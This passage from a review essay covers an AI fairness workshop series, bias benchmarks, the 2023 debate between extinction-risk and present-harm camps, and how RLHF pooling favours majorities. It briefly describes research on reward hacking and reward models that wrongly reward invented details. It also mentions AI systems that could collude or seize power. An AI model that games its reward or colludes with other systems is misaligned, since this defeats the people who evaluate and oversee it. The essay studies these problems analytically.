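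Even so, the design would only partly test the alignment worry. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment*, the project's page for volunteers, the extension logs each video people click, its position in the list and the time. The treatment group may click on different videos because it saw different ones, not because its tastes changed. To separate these explanations, the researchers could show both groups the same recommendations at the end and see whether their choices still differ. The volunteers had also presumably used YouTube for years, so the experiment measures the effect of reducing personalisation, which may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing it.

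The best related evidence concerns political attitudes and gives some reason for doubt. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Guess, Knox, Stewart and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. The researchers could not rule out effects on small vulnerable groups or effects from long exposure, which the alignment argument concerns.

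### Measuring bias in generated text

The 2024 workshop returned to the more basic problem of how to measure fairness. Researchers had developed the standard measures for classifiers, and the organisers said in their abstract on the NeurIPS site that it was still unclear how to reconcile those measures with large generative models, which produce text or images.

With the bank, a researcher can count approvals and check later who repaid. If someone asks a language model, a program that generates text, to write job references for two equally good employees from different groups, there are no approvals to count and usually no single correct reference from which to calculate an error rate. The researcher must first decide what to measure, such as warmth, length or mentions of leadership, and then find a person or another program to score it, and that scorer may also be biased. The same model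 also writes stories and gives medical advice, and being fair at one task doesn't guarantee being fair at another.

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) avoid these difficulties by making the model choose from a few fixed answers. Fixed answers can be counted, but they bring new problems. The organisers noted, for example, that a model may be biased towards particular tokens (the pieces of words it processes), which would distort its fairness score.

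In *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis*, a paper in the 2024 proceedings, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods from clinical trials. They sorted the factors that might affect a model's answer into three kinds: the subject of the question, how it is asked, and the model and its settings. They then checked which combinations a benchmark covers and analysed the factors together, whereas earlier studies had compared one to three at a time. They tried this on SocialStigmaQA, which has 10,360 questions built from 37 social situations and 93 stigmatised identities or conditions.

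*Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design*, a short companion paper by Powers, Baldini and colleagues, shows what can go wrong, using the race and ethnicity questions in BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. The questions vary mainly by stereotyped group (10 options), comparison group (16) and stereotype (20). They also vary by gender (four options), whether the question is negative (two), amount of context (three), use of names (two) and format (three). Covering every combination would take about 460,000 questions, many of them senseless, so any benchmark has to leave most of them out.

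Omissions in a benchmark's design can make one bias look like another. BBQ compares Roma people with only a few other groups, so an apparent bias against Roma might really be a bias in favour of those few. BBQ's designers also did not treat gender as a factor, though over half of its nearly 2,000 questions about African Americans have male subjects. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to 30% of questions about men and 10% of questions about women, whatever their ethnicity. If three-quarters of the questions about one ethnic group are about men, the model scores 25% for that group. If only a quarter of the questions about another group are about men, it scores 15%. The difference would look like ethnic bias, although the model's answers vary only by gender.

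Powers and colleagues show only that BBQ's published analysis could not exclude this, not that it happened. Their method can't recover combinations that nobody tested, and testing many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. The method may be most useful for designing future benchmarks.

### Comparing methods for reducing bias

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, found a similar weakness in comparisons of methods for making classifiers fairer. An earlier benchmark had tested seven such methods and named HSIC the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. The benchmark used a single set of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns and how many examples it processes at once.

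Ganesh and colleagues reran the benchmark's code with other settings. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records used to predict income, HSIC did best with the original settings, but two other methods matched or beat it when the settings changed. When the model learned fast from large batches of examples, most of the leading methods failed altogether, and two that had looked mediocre did well. HSIC was also not clearly the best on two small datasets. It compares pairs of examples within a batch, and small batches contain few pairs.

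They then compared each method's best runs, meaning those that no other run of the same method beat on both accuracy and fairness. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on one. The choice of method can therefore depend on other factors, such as training time and "ambiguity", the share of people whose result changes between models of similar accuracy.

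| Method | Training time, large census dataset | Ambiguity, Adult dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 6 min 45 s | 17% |
| DiffDP | 6 min 50 s | 30% |
| HSIC | 10 min 5 s | 28% |
| PRemover | 9 min 50 s | 34% |
| AdvDebias | 6 min 50 s | 47% |

DiffDP, which penalises the gap in approval rates directly, is nearly as fast as training with no fairness method. More troubling, the last column shows that all of these methods make individual results more arbitrary on this dataset, which a group measure doesn't detect. With AdvDebias, nearly half the people could get a different answer from an equally good model.

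Comparing best runs is reasonable if the user has the resources to search through many settings, but less so for a small organisation that trains a model once. It also makes selective reporting easier. Ganesh and colleagues warned that a company could, deliberately or not, report the fairness of a favourable run.

Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond settings to the tests themselves. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, applied several widely used bias evaluations to the same language models and got different rankings. At most one of the rankings can be right about bias in general, though each may be right about the narrower thing it measures. Lum, Anthis and colleagues, in *Bias in Language Models*, compared standard tests of occupational gender bias, which look at a single predicted word, with longer and more realistic writing tasks.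 They found no significant correlation between the two, so a company that picked the least biased model on the standard test would learn little about how it behaves in use.

This weakness is worse in evaluations for catastrophic risks. Lum and colleagues could compare a quick test with realistic use because people already use language models to write. There are no real cases of an AI seizing power with which to compare a test for willingness to do so, so researchers have to rely on artificial situations and argue that they resemble the real one.

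### The 2023 dispute

While the workshop was turning to these questions, a public argument broke out over which AI risks deserved attention. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not, it called on governments to impose a pause. The letter raised the possibility of propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace humanity and loss of control over civilisation. It also called for regulators, audits, liability for harm and ways to mark AI-generated content.

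The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. Nine days after the letter, the four published a reply. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including the marking of AI-generated content, but thought fearmongering and hype about imagined powerful minds overshadowed those recommendations. They said companies' choices were already causing harms, and named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose how they build their systems and be accountable for what the systems produce.

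The two texts therefore had more policies in common than their tone suggests, but they differed on what the policies were for. The reply's complaint has become known as the distraction argument. In its simplest form, the argument is that attention, money and political time are limited, and talk of extinction leaves less of them for present harms. The argument is about priorities, so it does not show that the risk of extinction is small, and it could be correct even if the risk were real.

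Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

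That is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias. It is much weaker evidence about resources. Survey respondents can be very worried about both kinds of risk, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice and a legislature has limited time. The participants were also members of the public, while the reply was mainly about regulators and companies, who hear these arguments for years.

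Swoboda and colleagues take a philosophical approach in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), reconstructing and assessing the distraction argument and two others. They did so because sceptics had mostly made their case in the media and academic writers had seldom examined it closely. This method can identify the premises the argument needs, but determining whether money or political time moved from one cause to the other would require records of grants, hiring and legislation from before and after 2023, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

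Some people who work on AI safety have their own complaint, which might be called the scoping argument. They say that an engineer needs to know what to change and how to tell when it has worked, and that a call for justice or for an end to oppression provides neither. They accept that catastrophic risks may be speculative, but argue that researchers can at least break them into technical problems.

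This objection has some merit, since the 2024 organisers themselves listed how to put context-dependent definitions of fairness into practice as an open question. But many of the demands in the reply were for disclosure and legal responsibility, which are jobs for legislators, so it doesn't matter that engineers can't build them. Alignment also has the same problem, since "what people value" is at least as vague as "fair". The lending example shows the risk of preferring whatever is easiest to specify, because equal approval rates are a clear target but leave group B worse off in that case.

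The workshop's own texts were neutral in this dispute. The 2024 abstract does not mention the pause letter, extinction or distraction, and Dieng's *Call for Papers for the Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics* (2024) does not mention the dispute either. It invited safety researchers to submit work "related to algorithmic (un)fairness", which left open whether fairness or catastrophe should come first.

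## 2025 and 2026: alignment as the workshop's theme, and studies of the divide

### The sixth edition

The 2026 workshop, on alignment procedures and agentic systems, took place on 26 April. In the call for papers, Dieng asked how fairness research must change as AI systems "increasingly reason, adapt, and act autonomously". The topics included fair learning of values and preferences, cultural differences in alignment, oversight of agents, and trade-offs between fairness, alignment and performance. The list did not mention catastrophic risk, though papers on oversight of agents could address it. Authors could submit papers of six to nine pages or "tiny papers" of up to three.

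Tang and colleagues' published programme lists each paper's authors but not its title, so the four workshop papers described below are matched to it by their author lists. Their current versions may differ from those presented in April.

### How preference training can favour a majority

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to the pooled choices of all the raters. Finally, they train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

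The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores *r* into a probability that raters will pick answer A over answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If 70 of 100 raters like short answers, 30 like long ones, and each rater picks the kind they like 85% of the time, short answers win 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of the comparisons. The formula therefore puts short answers ahead by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58 points. A single group with a mild preference for short answers would have produced the same lead, so the model no longer shows that the raters disagreed.

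The third step can then turn a modest preference for short answers into a chatbot that almost always gives them. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. If the chatbot started out giving short and long answers equally often, the best it can do under the penalty is to give short ones with odds of e^(0.58/β) to 1. That is 64% of the time when β is 1, but 99.7% when β is 0.1, in which case the 30% of people who like long answers would almost never get one.

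Length is a fairly harmless example, because users can ask for a longer answer. Users would find it harder to correct for a majority's view of a moral or political question, particularly if they don't know that the raters disagreed.

In the workshop paper *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested pooling in a small simulation. They created 60 artificial raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed and technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled data agreed with unseen raters only 46.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Agreement was 56.2% for one group and about 41% and 40% for the other two. The researchers then sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each. Agreement rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell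 from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority, but they simulated three groups of equal size, so this is weak evidence that pooling favours the largest one. They also tested on only a quarter of the raters, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group and a margin of error of around 11 points on each group's figure. The overall improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but the narrower gap could easily be due to it. A real chatbot would also have to identify which cluster each new user belongs to.

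Other researchers propose changes at different steps. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests feedback weighted to represent the population. This weighting helps if the raters are unrepresentative, as paid contractors often are, but in the example above, nearly everyone would still get short answers even with a representative 70–30 split. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds fairness constraints, including demographic parity, into the reward model.

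A reward model's values come from the language model it is built from as well as from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the values of ten leading reward models differed according to which language model they were built from, a difference that better sampling of raters would not fix.

### Three papers by alignment and safety researchers

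Pooling causes similar trouble when people vote on finished models. On LMArena, a public website, users compare answers from two language models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied an alternative in which the votes produce a lottery, a set of probabilities for picking each model. A maximal lottery is one that no rival beats on average in the pooled votes. Khalaf and colleagues proposed a robust lottery, which makes the worst result in any group of voters as good as possible:

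maximise over *p*: min over groups *g* and rivals *q* of *p*ᵀ*M*_g*q*

*M*_g holds each model's margin of victory over every other model in group *g*, and a margin of 0.6 means winning 80% of the votes.

In their example, English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 1 to Model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by the same margin. If three-quarters of the votes come from English speakers, Model 1 beats both rivals overall, and the maximal lottery always picks it. But among Spanish speakers, Model 1 wins only 20% of the time against Model 3. The robust lottery picks Model 1 two-thirds of the time and Model 2 one-third of the time, and it wins at least 40% of the time against any model in either group.

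The drawback is that English speakers get a model they like less a third of the time. The approach applies the familiar fairness standard of doing the best for the worst-off group, which makes most sense when nobody can tell which group a user is in. A site that can detect the language of a question could offer Spanish speakers a different model.

When Khalaf and colleagues split real LMArena votes into four groups by language, the maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its choices over four models. Khalaf and Flavio Calmon also work on reward hacking, a standard safety problem in which optimising for an imperfect score makes the results worse. They studied it with Verdun and others in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

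Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for flaws in the score itself. One language model suggested features that a reward model might wrongly reward, and others rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward but led a separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the answer less favourably. This resembles the insurer's counterfactual test, but it changes a feature of the text instead of a person's race.

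The reward model they tested led a major benchmark at the time. They found 17 candidate biases, ten of which held up on new questions. In answers about politics, for example, the model gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between the words. It also rewarded invented details about events that never happened, although the judge preferred answers with those details only 16% of the time. "Bias" here means a systematic scoring error, and none of the 17 concerns how the model treats a social group. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, funded the work. The paper's presence at a fairness workshop shows how broadly the organisers read their theme, although the same method could test whether a reward model penalises dialect or particular names.

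Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe *GT-HarmBench* as safety research. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios structured as simple games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or race ahead, without knowing what a rival will do. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both race than if both limit their weapons.

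Across 15 language models, 39% of choices did not give the best combined result. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. Changing the rules, for instance by adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the individual scores matter less than the wide variation between models.

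Such choices may not all be failures. The scenario asks for advice to one minister, who may not want the best combined result, so scoring the model by that result means deciding in advance whose interests it should serve. The combined result is also a poor measure of fairness. Cobben and colleagues considered a standard based only on the worse-off player's result, but reported combined results because the standards they considered agreed in 90% of scenarios. The exceptions, which would matter most to a fairness researcher, were all in the game of Chicken, where the combined total is often as high when one side gives way as when both cooperate.

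### Who works with whom

The UK government separated fairness from AI safety when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

Safety and ethics researchers face no such rule, but Roytburg and Miller argued that they keep apart anyway. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues and kept those with at least one keyword from a list of safety and ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics and anything between is mixed. They scored each researcher the same way, using all of that person's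 papers.

The main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations are between members of the same community. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 links between the communities, those shares imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a community. This calculation works only if there are two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network, all of whom have at least two papers, are mixed.

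Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they handled these people, but they can't have left them out. If someone has only pure safety papers, all their co-authors have at least one safety paper and so cannot be pure ethics authors. Without the mixed authors, there would be no links between the communities, and the figure would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, perhaps according to which keywords each author used more. That undercuts the paper's description of the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

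The measure is also partly circular, because a joint paper both links two people and moves their scores in the same direction. Two people who write all their papers together always get the same score. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling also removes this effect. Some of the apparent separation would remain even if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

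A rougher but cleaner check is to count the authors who stick to one field. Of the 6,442 papers, 44.6% are pure safety and 45.9% pure ethics. If an author's two papers were drawn at random from this collection, the chance that both would be pure and on the same side would be 0.446² + 0.459², or about 41%. The actual share of one-sided authors is 49%, and many of them have more than two papers, which makes staying on one side by chance less likely. So researchers do specialise, though the 83.1% figure probably overstates the split.

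The choice of keywords strongly affects how work like the Lens series is scored. The 2020 workshop's title contains "algorithmic fairness" from the ethics list and "interpretability" from the safety list, so it scores 1/2, which is mixed. The 2021 title has "robustness" in place of "interpretability" and scores 0, because the safety list has only "AI robustness". The abstract by Gopinadh and colleagues is entirely about fairness, but it counts as pure safety because it contains "human feedback" from the safety list and nothing from the ethics list. These scores are approximate because the published lists have about 80 terms each, while Roytburg and Miller report using 114 and 102.

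Their claim that a few people hold the two communities together is weaker. The most connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because some people have many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection as unusually fragile. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. But it fell by slightly more with shuffled labels, and by much more in networks with randomly rewired links. In the abstract of the version they published in July 2026, they no longer claim that removing a few authors or papers dramatically increases the separation.

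The results on distance between researchers are mixed. The table shows the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of co-authors no longer than each length.

| Links in the chain | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three links, pairs of researchers from different communities are the least connected, as one would expect if there were a divide. Within five, they are connected more often than pairs of ethics researchers, but less often than the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels. By seven links, the difference between same-community and cross-community pairs is no longer statistically significant. The separation seems to be real among close colleagues and to fade quickly beyond them.

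Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their study does not fully cover workshops. It probably misses nearly all of the Lens series, along with other workshops where people from the two communities might meet before they write anything together.

### What the two fields write about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four ways of handling the tension between the fields: attacking the other side ("radical confrontation"), ignoring it ("disengagement"), working alongside it without much exchange ("compartmentalized coexistence") and looking for common problems while being open about disagreements ("critical bridging").

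The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Papers with low scores on both measures count as disengaged.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Number in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |
| Coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |

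The remaining 95.4% are classed as disengaged, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as deliberately refusing to engage. The scores can't distinguish refusal from a difference in topic, since a paper on fair lending that never mentions loss of control may just be about lending. It is also hard to know whether 95.4% is high without a similar count for two fields with good relations.

The smaller categories are also uncertain. The researchers checked all the papers that the model first placed in these categories, but only 100 of those it labeled disengaged. If it mislabeled 2% of the rest, that would add nearly 70 papers to the 163 in the table. The researchers agreed only moderately with the model at first, and agreement improved after they read its explanations and reconsidered their own scores.

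The more useful part of the study maps the problems the two fields share. Both work on unreliable benchmarks, data that changes after training, malicious use, weak governance and explaining what models do, but often with different goals. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that help a person challenge a decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh thought the most striking overlap was in methods for learning human values and preferences, a subject near the top of the 2026 workshop's call. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward models, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each.

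Robustness, by contrast, is a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 bridging papers. The scoring explains much of the apparent contradiction with the 2021 workshop, which was about combining fairness and robustness. A paper that uses a technique from the other field "purely as methodology" gets a low score for integration. The study of toxic comments, which used a robustness method to make a classifier fairer, would probably count as disengaged because it did not discuss safety researchers' concerns. The sample also leaves out most fairness papers from general machine learning conferences, where this kind of borrowing is most likely.

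So the two fields can share a lot of mathematics without discussing each other's priorities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mainly measure the discussion. Even the papers that do engage more often treat discrimination as a risk than work on methods for fairness. Between 42% and 50% of them treat it as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers, and 18% to 25% work on fairness methods, compared with 30%. The differences between engaged and disengaged papers are not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

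Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several joint projects. One is to study how safeguards interfere with each other, since filters that reduce toxic language can also make a model treat marginalised groups worse. Another is to study AI systems that are safe individually but fail together, through collusion or a shared flaw. They found only six papers that addressed this second problem and engaged with the other field. Cobben and colleagues brought a similar subject to the workshop.
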